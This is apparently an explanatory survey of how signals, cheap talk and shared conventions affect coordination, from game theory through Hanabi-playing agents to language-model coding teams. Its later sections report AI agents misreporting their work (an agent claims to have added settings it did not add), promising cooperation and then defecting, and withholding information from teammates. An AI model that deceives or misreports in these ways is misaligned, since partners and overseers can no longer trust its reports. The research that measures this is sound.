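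When one player can send a message before the move, a level-1 speaker hunts rabbits and says so, because this speaker thinks the listener will choose at random anyway. A level-2 speaker expects the listener to believe the message, so this speaker announces the stag and hunts it. A level-2 listener expects to hear "rabbits". On hearing "stag" instead, this listener concludes that the speaker must be an honest level-0 player, too simple to deceive anyone, and joins the hunt. The pair therefore hunts stag whenever the speaker is level 2 or higher.

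If both players speak, level-1 players do what the other announces. They don't know in advance what that will be, so they announce a move at random. Players at level 2 and above announce the stag and hunt it. Suppose 40% of players are level 1 and the rest are higher. With one speaker, 60% of pairs would hunt stag. With two, a pair could fail to hunt stag only if both players were level 1, and 88% of pairs would hunt it. These figures are close to the 53% and 91% in the 1992 experiment, but the theory describes first encounters, while the experimental figures come from the last 11 of 22 rounds. The theory also doesn't explain why Burton and colleagues found the opposite.

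The theory also identifies cases in which communication does harm, for example by adding noise. If the safest option is also the best for everyone, two level-1 players will both choose it without exchanging messages. If they do exchange messages, each follows the other's random announcement, and they choose different moves half the time.

Talk can also help one player take advantage of the other. Suppose two drivers meet where the road narrows, and each can push ahead or hold back. If both hold back, they edge past each other and get 2.5 each. If one pushes ahead, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both push ahead, they get nothing. Without messages, level-1 and level-3 drivers hold back and level-2 drivers push ahead. If 20% are level 2, the average payoff is about 2.2. When one driver can announce a plan, the two coordinate perfectly, but the average payoff falls to 2 because one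 always pushes ahead and the other always holds back.

Outright deception is a third possibility. In the next game, the row player always does better with W than with X.

| | Column: Y | Column: Z |
|---|---|---|
| Row: W | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Row: X | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without messages, players at level 1 and above choose W and Y. If the row player can speak, a level-2 row player will announce X, hoping the other will choose Z, then play W for a payoff of 4. Level-1 and level-2 listeners believe the message, while a level-3 listener ignores it. "I'll play X" isn't self-committing, so a listener who applied Farrell and Rabin's first test would have detected the lie. Ellingsen and Östling also construct larger games in which a listener needs more and more steps of reasoning to detect every possible lie, so real players would coordinate better if they couldn't talk.

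The theory assumes that people slightly prefer to be honest. Without this preference, messages have no effect in the model, because even level-1 players have no reason to believe them. The assumption is reasonable, since a third of the rabbit hunters in Charness's experiment told the truth even though a lie might have earned them more.

In larger groups, everyone may need to announce their plans. In a *weakest-link* game, the result depends on whoever contributes least, as when a convoy can go no faster than its slowest vehicle. If one member stays silent, a cautious player has to allow that this person might contribute little, and so has little reason to contribute more. Ellingsen and Östling's theory predicts full coordination if all players announce their plans to everyone and think at least two steps ahead. They quote a review by Camerer and Weber, which found that large groups do need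 this much communication to reach the best outcome.

### When confirmations never end

In the games described so far, every message arrived. When messages can get lost, confirming each one can prevent coordination altogether, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989. In his *electronic mail game*, two players must act together, but only one knows whether the conditions are right. Their computers automatically confirm every message until one gets lost.

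Suppose two rescue teams are waiting on opposite sides of a mountain. The weather is usually too bad to set out, and only the first team can see when it clears. In clear weather, each team gets 1 if both go and nothing if both stay, while a team that goes alone loses 2. When the weather clears, the first team's radio reports it, the second team's radio confirms the report, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

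1. If the second team hears nothing, the weather is probably bad, so it stays.
2. Suppose the first team's radio has reported clear weather but received no confirmation. Either the report or the confirmation got lost. The report is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, because the second team could send a confirmation only if the report had arrived. If the report got lost, the second team is staying. Going would therefore earn the first team at best 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2, or about −0.5, so it stays.
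3. Suppose the second team's radio has confirmed the report but heard nothing more. There is a 50.3% chance that its confirmation got lost, and then the first team is staying, for the reason just given. So the second team stays as well.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, because whoever sent the last one always thinks it is slightly more likely to have been lost than received. The radios would exchange about 100 messages on average, yet neither team would go, even though both would know that the weather was clear.

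Sending fewer confirmations solves the problem. If the radios sent only the first report, the first team could be 99% sure that it had arrived. Provided the second team goes whenever it gets a report, going would then earn the first team 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 on average. Both teams could follow this rule and would fail only one time in 100. Confirmations do harm here because the chain has no agreed end, unlike the exchange of whistle signals on American inland waters, which is complete after a single answer.

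*Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's result still holds when the messages are timed more realistically, and that it can extend to more than two players. But real people might not follow the argument that far. Someone who thinks only two or three steps ahead would probably set out after a few confirmations.

Binmore and Samuelson later predicted that players would pay more attention to messages if sending one were a choice or cost something. *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2012) tested this prediction and found little support for it, and in some cases the opposite. Charging for messages can also discourage people from sending them. *Speech Is Silver, Silence Is Golden* (Andersson and Holm, 2013) found strong signs that players in a coordination game with costly communication left it to others to pay.

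### Messages and moves

A player can also show intent by starting to act. Suppose Calliope sees Artemis set off towards the stag, and turning back would reduce Artemis's payoff by *c*. If Artemis actually plans to hunt rabbit, fooling Calliope raises her own payoff from 7 to 8, so the feint is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 1. An honest stag hunter never loses *c*, because she doesn't turn back. In this game, saying "I'll hunt stag" is not convincing, but setting off towards the stag is convincing if *c* is even slightly more than 1.

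How hard it is to reverse a movement depends on how far it has gone. The first part may be almost as easy to fake as a message, as it was for the robot that feinted towards the wrong door. The movement becomes better evidence of intent as it gets harder to reverse.

Players can also learn what others expect from what they pay to take part. Charness describes an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues (1993) in which people bid for places in a group coordination game. After the auction, groups moved strongly towards the best outcome, which never happened without an auction. Someone who pays a high price for a place presumably expects to earn more than that, and the other players can infer this about everyone who paid. However, the auction may also have selected the more optimistic players.

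Messages have the advantage of being reversible. If Pat and Chris announce different places, they can try again, and extra rounds of messages helped in the 1989 experiment. If they have already bought nonrefundable tickets to different places, it is too late. A costly move works best when one player makes it first and the other sees it in time. In Charness's choice-first condition, the sender had already made an irreversible move, but the receiver couldn't see it and had only the sender's word for what it was.

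## Agents trained together, with and without a message channel

Unlike people who exchange messages in an experiment, who already share a language, software agents can start with a message channel and no language. Their messages can acquire meanings as the agents train. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards.

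Suppose two agents share a reward for getting through a door, and only the first can see whether it is open. The first agent can switch on a lamp, which it does at random at first. If by chance it uses the lamp slightly more often when the door is open, the second agent earns more by going to the door when the lamp is on. The first agent then earns more by using the lamp consistently, and after many rounds "on" means "open". Nobody designed this convention, and a different accident early on would have produced the opposite one.

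Positions can acquire meaning in the same way, because agents that see one another can learn to respond to where their teammates are.

### Three pursuers and a faster evader

*Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* tested this in a simulated chase, where three pursuers with no message channel try to catch an evader that can move faster than they can. The field wraps around at its edges, so the evader can't escape for good or get trapped against a wall. The evader follows a fixed rule of heading for the widest gap between the pursuers, giving more weight to the nearer ones. Each pursuer sees every agent's position and chooses only its own direction. A capture earns 50 points, and each step without one subtracts 0.1.

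Slow pursuers that move at random almost never catch anything, so at first they would get no reward to learn from. The researchers started the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed and lowered this in steps to 0.4. In the earliest phase, the pursuers also gathered experience by running straight at the evader, so that each learned to chase before it had to learn teamwork. Training worked only when both measures were used together.

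The trained pursuers could still catch the evader when they moved at half its speed. Pursuers that always ran straight at it began to fail once the speeds were equal. Two better teams had failed by the time the pursuers' speed fell to 80% of the evader's. One used a hand-written encircling strategy, and the other had the same training as the successful team, but its members couldn't see each other.

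The most informative comparison is probably with the team whose members couldn't see one another. Each had settled into a fixed role, always closing in from the same angle. The pursuers that could see one another also had preferred angles, but they adjusted them during the chase and sometimes seemed to move away from the evader to keep the formation intact.

The researchers also measured how much one pursuer's move revealed about a teammate's next move, using *mutual information*. This is zero if two things are unrelated and one bit if knowing the first answers a 50-50 yes-or-no question about the second. The trained team reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the others.

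This number doesn't prove that the pursuers were responding to one another. At low speeds it rose slightly even for pursuers that ran straight at the evader and ignored their teammates. The researchers call this "phantom coordination". The three independent chases happened to form a triangle around the evader, which made the pursuers' moves look related. Some of the trained team's 0.375 bits may come from the same effect.

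A better test is to change what an agent believes about its teammate and see whether its performance suffers. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) did this with agents that make human-readable estimates, such as which way a teammate is facing, and choose their actions based on them. Altering the estimates showed which agents were coordinating and which were acting independently. The coordinating agents relied heavily on their teammate's orientation.

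### Messages that nobody uses

A message channel needs the same kind of test. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, propose two checks. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that the receiver acts differently because of the messages. Agents can learn to signal even when no receiver acts on the messages.

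In a hypothetical warehouse, a screen shows two robots, A and B, whether the next order is in the red aisle or the blue one. Red and blue orders are equally common. Before moving, A beeps once for red and twice for blue. Both robots then go to the aisle shown on the screen.

| Screen | A's beeps | A goes to | B goes to | B goes to if someone swaps the beeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | One | Red | Red | Red |
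| Blue | Two | Blue | Blue | Blue |

The beeps predict A's move perfectly, so the two share a full bit of mutual information. The beeps also predict B's move perfectly, but B goes by the screen, so swapping them doesn't change where it goes. Someone who recorded only the beeps and the movements might wrongly conclude that A was directing B. If B had learned the job without a screen, it would have had to rely on the beeps, and swapping them would send it to the wrong aisle.

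Correlation can also fail to detect that an agent is using a message. Suppose the screen shows whether the robots should work in the same aisle or in different ones, and A's beeps announce which aisle it has chosen. B needs the beeps every time. But if "same" and "different" are equally common, B goes to the announced aisle half the time, and across all rounds the beeps and B's moves show no correlation. Lowe and colleagues raised this objection to the measure that the pursuit study later used. They recommend changing only the message and checking whether the receiver's choice changes.

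They applied both checks to pairs of agents that could exchange messages before choosing moves in simple games. Each agent had its own payoffs, so their interests only partly matched. Both agents could see all the payoffs, which changed at random every round. The messages came to predict the sender's move, but the receivers hardly used them. When each agent had two possible moves, changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of games. With eight possible moves, that share rose to 99.9%.

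In another version, the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the receiver saw it, throughout training. The original messages still predicted the sender's move about as well, scoring 0.198 compared with 0.202 without the scrambling, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. So the messages weren't left over from a time when they had been useful.

This happened because a single neural network produced both an agent's move and its message. To choose good moves, the network had to sort situations by the move that suited them, and the message output drew on the same information. When the researchers used separate networks for moves and messages, the score fell to 0.028.

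The receivers also had little to gain from listening, since the payoffs already showed what the sender would probably do.

### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players need information from their partners to do well. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to play each of the five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5.

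On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if it isn't the next in its colour;
- discard a card, which regains a hint token;
- spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to name a colour or number and point out all the partner's cards that have it.

If the team loses all three lives, it scores zero.

A hint is an explicit signal, though it describes the partner's cards rather than the sender's next move. Playing or discarding a card is an implicit cue. For example, a player who passes up a move that looks good may have seen something in their partner's hand that makes the move bad.

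The hint "this card is green" is true whoever gives it, and researchers call such information *grounded*. A player can also infer from the hint that the card is safe to play, but only if the players share a convention of pointing out a card's colour when the card is safe to play.

Agents usually learn Hanabi by *self-play*, in which they train with copies of themselves. They become very good at it, but partly through conventions that no outsider could guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that hinted one particular colour to make its partner discard their first card, while a separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with partners from other training runs.

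### Training that rules out private conventions

*Other-Play*, the remedy Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes arbitrary choices useless during training. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents trained separately by self-play will each settle on one of the nine, but probably not the same one, so they average only 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

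An Other-Play agent finds this lever because it trains with a partner whose labels are shuffled. In symbols, it looks for the strategy π that maximizes

the average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where *J* is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Shuffling the nine equal levers ruins any agreement to use, say, the third one, but it never moves the 0.9 lever. In Hanabi, the researchers shuffled the colours separately for each player, so "blue means discard" could no longer work.

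Other-Play raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Agents that also had to predict whether their cards were playable scored 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it, so the prediction task helped too.

It also seemed to help with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. (These scores include points from games in which the team lost all its lives.)

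However, shuffling colours can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that is just as private but still works however the colours are shuffled. Other-Play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries in advance.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) introduced *off-belief learning*, in which an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. The agent can still learn from a hint that a card is green, but it infers nothing from the partner's choice to give that hint. For future moves, it assumes that both players will act well on such facts, so it still learns to give useful hints.

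The researchers illustrate this with a two-player game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

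Self-play agents learn to use the light and score 10 with their training partner. With a stranger, they score 10 if "on" means the same animal to both agents and −10 if it doesn't. If the chance that they agree is *q* and Bob always guesses, using the light scores 20*q* − 10 on average. Agents trained with off-belief learning remove the barrier instead, which always scores 5, so the light is the better choice only if *q* is above 75%.

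An agent that interprets its partner in this way is at level 1. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 player had made them, so it can infer, for example, that its partner tends to point out useful cards. Each higher level builds on the one below it in the same way. In theory, each level has only one solution, so separate training runs should reach nearly the same strategy. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi from the 2021 paper.

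| Training method | Own training partner | Separately trained partner | Bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 row shows that a team can score almost 21 points without any conventions. Compared with this, the self-play agents' private conventions gained them about three points with familiar partners and cost them about 18 with unfamiliar ones. (The self-play agents had a somewhat different network design, so the comparison is approximate.)

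### Partners that play like people

More recent work has tested these methods with better stand-ins for people. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built their two-player bots from records of 101,096 online games. They trained networks to imitate the players, then let them improve through self-play with a penalty for straying from human habits. This second step cut the share of games in which the bots lost all their lives from between 11% and 18% to 0.1% or less.

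Off-belief learning did best with these bots, averaging 21.04 points without using any human data. Other-Play averaged 13.91 and plain self-play 10.16. The bots averaged 22.76 when they played with each other. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the human players' conventions, though Dizdarević and colleagues tested it on just 100 games.

Most researchers still test agents with "strangers" from separate runs of the same code. Real strangers would probably come from different programmers, who make different technical choices. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this matters by training 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative card game. They dropped 11 that played badly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 when paired within the same version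 and 4.85 when paired across versions. Testing with separate runs of the same code therefore seems fair for this method and game, but the result doesn't tell us about partners trained by a different method, or about people.

### Conventions in words

Language models can also draw on the meanings of words, which may help them agree or give them new ways to disagree. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play the cat-and-dog game. In one round, Google's Gemini 3 Pro found nothing to favour either meaning of "on", but then chose the cat as the natural meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the dog as the natural meaning. Alphabetical order wouldn't reliably settle such a disagreement, because cat comes before dog in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

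Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models a short written rule against using any convention that an equivalent one could replace. The models consistently removed the barrier and collected their 5 points. The rule hurt performance in tasks where the agents needed to establish a convention as they went along, because they kept choosing the safe option. Without the rule, more capable models weren't reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe solution, while a much larger Qwen model didn't.

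Newer models do much better when they can test their ideas. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write programs that would play well with unfamiliar partners. Each model had up to two hours to write a program, try it out with copies of itself and revise it. The finished program then played without help from the model.

On all six layouts of Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen, programs from separate runs worked together better than agents from the earlier methods in the comparison. On the two layouts that require partners to form a convention during the game, the best earlier method averaged 23 points or less with unfamiliar partners, while programs from four leading models averaged 120 to 218. Some of the programs signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it and switch to another. People in the corridor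 experiment similarly learned what a robot's turn signal meant by watching the robot use it.

The Hanabi results show what a shared description of the conventions adds. One test partner was Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a published set of conventions used by human players.

| Agent | Agent from a separate run | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a strong bonus for randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
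| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, conventions supplied | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, conventions supplied | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first row shows why it isn't enough to test agents only with partners from separate runs of the same method. These agents coordinate almost perfectly with one another, but they score less than half as much with the human-like bots and almost nothing with Will-Hanabi. They have all arrived at the same conventions, which differ from the ones people use.

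The rules of Hanabi don't determine which conventions people adopt, so an agent has to learn them from examples or from a description. Supplying a description raised the score of Fable's programs with Will-Hanabi from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The description didn't help with the human-like bots, perhaps because it covered only the most basic conventions, which the recorded players mixed with others.

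The programs were weaker than neural networks at keeping track of a long game. Chirra and colleagues therefore trained a network by self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as the program. This taught the network the program's conventions while it gained skill through self-play. It achieved the best or nearly the best score with every kind of partner, as the last row shows.

It is less clear how much the language models benefited from training on similar text. They may share ideas about what a move naturally means, which would help their programs coordinate, just as shared background knowledge helps people cooperate with strangers. Memorized solutions probably aren't the main explanation, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchen layouts and its programs still beat the earlier methods on all of them. Every partner in these tests was software, so the scores don't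 measure how well the programs would work with people who misremember a convention or change it halfway through a game.

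## Language-model agents that announce their plans

The game-playing agents in the last section had to learn what a signal meant or work from a shared list of conventions. Language-model agents working on the same software can tell one another their plans in English, for example "I'll edit lines 100 to 104". In some set-ups they can also see one another's files, edits or moves, which serve as implicit cues.

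The messages are cheap talk, but on a shared task the agents have little reason to lie, because they all fail if the parts don't fit together. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, an announced plan is self-committing. Messages hardly helped in the best-known test, though these incentives suggest they should help a great deal.

### Two features for one program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 coding tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the two agents add different features to the same program. In one task, both agents have to change the same few lines of a function that sorts items into groups. One adds an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other adds an option to reverse the order of the groups.

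Each agent reads only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the program. It can message its partner at any time, and the partner receives the message at its next step. Neither can see the other's files, so they get no implicit cues until the work is finished.

Scoring has two stages:

1. A program merges the two sets of changes. If an ordinary merge doesn't produce working code, it tries keeping both versions of any lines that clash, and then has a small language model tidy up the conflict.
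2. It runs the tests for both features on the merged program. The pair passes only if both features work.

For comparison, a single agent did both parts of each task. The researchers also ran the pairs without the message tool, which directly tests whether messaging matters. All five models date from 2025.

| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
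| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

For the three strongest models, pairs of agents passed far fewer tasks than a single agent. Letting the agents message each other made no significant difference for any model, even though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging.

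With an ordinary merge alone, though, GPT-5 pairs would have passed 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. The later repair steps erased this advantage by fixing the work of many pairs that hadn't exchanged messages. So the messages mostly prevented clashes that the scoring program could fix anyway. They would be more useful on a project where nobody repairs the clashes afterwards.

Pairs in which an agent announced a plan in its first turn had a merge conflict 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. These are correlations, but the link between early plans and fewer conflicts was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels.

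The two agents extending the grouping function agreed on which lines each would edit, but that wasn't enough to coordinate their work. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about who would edit which lines, and never settled whether the function should ignore letter case by default. The first agent correctly made it ignore case, while the second reported the opposite setting.

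Khatua and colleagues see this as a gap in the models' abilities, but their prompt may also have contributed. It instructed agents to exchange exact line ranges and prevent merge conflicts, and gave much less guidance on agreeing how the features should behave.

### Unanswered questions, broken promises and ignored warnings

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

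*Poor communication* accounted for 26%. In one run, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and its partner never answered, so they continued with different assumptions. Other messages arrived too late to affect a decision or repeated a status report the partner had already received.

*Broken commitments* accounted for 32%. One agent promised to add two settings to the code and later reported that it had added both. The merged program contained only one of them, and the tests crashed. Its partner couldn't have checked the report because it had no access to the first agent's copy.

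*Wrong expectations about the partner* were the most common cause, at 42%. In one case, an agent had written a pattern to recognize a type of identification code, and warned its partner that adding the same section would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's incorrect version of the pattern, and the tests failed.

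The last two problems call for opposite remedies. Telling agents to be more sceptical would make them less likely to rely on false progress reports, but it would probably also make them more likely to fail to act on true warnings.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may explain some of the disbelief. Models learn to ask for evidence before they accept a claim, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them. But an agent can't get that evidence when it can't see its partner's work. They didn't test this hypothesis.

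The percentages also don't measure how often agents kept their promises overall, because the researchers looked only at failures. Estimating the likelihood ratio of a message such as "I've added both settings" would require successful runs for comparison.

### When agents can see each other's work

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the study's senior author, Diyi Yang, says the key bottleneck is social intelligence rather than coding skill. Later tests by the benchmark's team suggest that much of the problem was that the agents were isolated.

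In May 2026, the team reran 50 of the tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.5. The results are in CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 13 |
| One agent doing both parts | 24 |
| Two agents, messages and a shared code repository | 28 |
| Two agents, one of them the lead, with a shared task list and scratchpad | 31 |

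With messages alone, two GPT-5.5 agents did about half as well as a single agent. When they could also fetch each other's code, they passed more than twice as many tasks. The experiment had no condition with shared code but no messages, so it is unclear how much the messages contributed once the agents could share code.

Fifty tasks is a small sample. In another run of 50, one agent passed 27 and two agents with shared code passed 25, which reverses their order. On the full benchmark, which is more reliable, CooperBench (2026) reports pass rates of 56% for one agent, 51% for two with shared code and 61% for a team with a lead. Sharing code brought the pair close to the single agent's pass rate but not above it.

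Shared code also introduced a new kind of failure. In 32% of tasks, the two agents submitted identical changes. CooperBench explains that they had copied from each other until only one feature's solution remained. Agents can rely too much on implicit cues too.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, audited the benchmark and found 183 tasks with faulty tests, which required something that the instructions left out, left unclear or contradicted. In one task, a setting was named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the test. Without those tasks, GPT-5.5's pass rates rise to 66% for one agent, 59% for two with shared code and 74% for a team with a lead. The order stays the same because the faulty tests lowered all three rates.

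Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 47 of the sound tasks. One agent passed 26 and an ordinary pair passed 13, so the loss isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

Newer models may do better, but not all of them use a channel when they have one. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store of notes without telling them to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50. The two Claude models may have differed partly because the study ran them at different effort settings. The small GPT-5 nano coordinated in 45 of 49, so stronger models don't necessarily coordinate better.

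### A liar in the stag hunt

It is hard to score promises in coding because an agent can do what it promised but do it badly. A game makes it easier to compare what agents announce with what they do. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four language models play a stag hunt for five rounds. Each player gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. A player who hunts hare always gets 3, and one who hunts the stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts hare. Before each round, every player broadcasts one word.

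Hunting the stag is the better choice only if there is a more than 30% chance that all three other players will do so too. The researchers made one player announce "stag" every time but hunt hare, either always or half the time, depending on the game. The table shows how often the other players hunted the stag.

| Round | No liar | Liar always hunts hare | Liar hunts hare half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
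| 1 | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | 91% | 43% | 62% |
| 3 | 86% | 43% | 50% |
| 4 | 86% | 27% | 48% |
| 5 | 85% | 38% | 48% |

In the first round, nearly every player acted as if the announcements were true, because there was no record to check them against. After that, players could compare what each player had announced with what that player did, and many stopped hunting stag. Those who kept hunting stag got nothing for it when the liar always hunted hare.

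With the half-time liar, the agents may have given up on the stag too soon. If the three honest players had all kept hunting it, they would have got 10 points in half the rounds, or 5 on average. Hunting hare every time would have given them 3. They averaged 2.4 because they didn't all do the same thing. A partly reliable signal can still be worth following, but in this game only if all the honest players follow it.

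In these games, Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-V3 permanently stopped choosing stag after the first betrayal, while Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B usually went back to it. El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types, but GPT-4o doesn't fit well, because it stopped permanently in all 27 games in one set of groups and in only 10 of 27 in another. Most of these models date from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest, stopped permanently in all 17 games in one set of groups and in 8 of 14 in another.

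In another test, this time without a liar, the researchers let each player see only two of the other three players' messages. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt mentioned this limit and in every round when it didn't. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents worried about players whose messages they couldn't see.

That may be right, but the second prompt also left out the number of players. Even when everyone could see every message, cooperation was 70% with the first prompt and 100% with the second, so the wording itself affected cooperation. The agents that didn't know about the limit did well only because nobody was lying, and they would have been unprepared for a liar whose message they couldn't see.

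### Do agents do what they say?

Researchers told the liar in the stag hunt to deceive, but language models sometimes deceive without being told to. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of agents chose how much to contribute to a common effort. Average cooperation rose from 59% without messages to 92% when agents could send public ones, and Grok's rose from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen was the exception. It reached only 62% even when it could send every kind of message, and it sometimes promised to cooperate and then didn't. Its deception rate was 34% with only public messages and 20% with all kinds allowed.

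Private messages were much less useful, with average cooperation of 70%. Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time without communication but only 31.5% with private messages. The study's explanation is that private messages allow side deals that nobody can enforce, while public ones create norms that the group follows. Senders may also have more to lose by breaking a public promise because more agents see it.

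Agents can also mislead by leaving things out. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models told to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that could cooperate but didn't from those that couldn't, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

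A message may also help by making the sender more consistent. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play repeated two-player games. Without messages, the agents switched moves between rounds 64% of the time. Some switched every round, even in a game where one move was always better. With a one-sentence message before each round, switching fell to 19% and average payoffs rose. The switching rate doesn't show whether the agents did what they had announced. The effect also may not carry over to the leading models, which are far larger.

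*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) reversed the moves of corrupted agents both in the record that other agents read and in the game itself. The experiment therefore can't show whether the other agents were responding to what they read or to what happened to them in the game.

### One bad agreement

An agreement can harm a team even when every agent keeps it. In *TextCraft* (2026), two teams of two agents compete to destroy each other's bases in a strategy game. The researchers matched a team that could chat against a silent team of the same two models. In three games, they edited 16 of the chatting team's messages to remove one bad agreement, without directly changing any agent's orders. The edits turned chat from a disadvantage into an advantage.

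Messages normally arrived one turn after they were sent, so a plan could be out of date by the time a teammate read it. When the agents could exchange messages before choosing their orders, the same team went from winning none of eight games on one map to winning five. The extra exchange required a second call to the model every turn.

Other tasks do depend on messages. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) removed messages, private notes and step-by-step reasoning one at a time from agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4. Removing messages reduced coordination the most for both models, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on how far the agents got in the environment. The agents used messages to settle what to do together, who should act and when. The *CooperBench* agents already knew who was doing which feature, so they may have had less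 to gain from such messages.

### Which remedies work

Improving the prompt is the simplest remedy, but it helped only marginally when Khatua and colleagues repeatedly revised theirs in response to failures. Changing what agents can see and do has worked better.

| Remedy | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scratchpad, in a team with a lead | GPT-5.5 | 15 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
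| Shared task list, in a team with a lead | GPT-5.5 | 20 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Reporting protocol, in a team with a lead | GPT-5.5 | 35 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Tests passed on to the next agent | GPT-5.5 | 19 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Rules enforced by software, not only written down | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 22% |

In teams with a lead, the lead built its own feature and then combined it with its partner's. This took time, and the median task lasted 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent working alone. Having a lead also helped little without the scratchpad that the agents used to share code. When CooperBench removed it, the team passed 15 tasks, compared with 13 for two agents with only messages.

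*Shared plans.* The task list showed who was doing what, and the team passed 11 fewer tasks without it. Removing the protocol, under which the lead spent turns reminding its partner to mark items as done, did no harm. The pass rate on the full benchmark was 62% without the protocol and 61% with it. A list that both agents can consult seems to help more than repeated progress reports.

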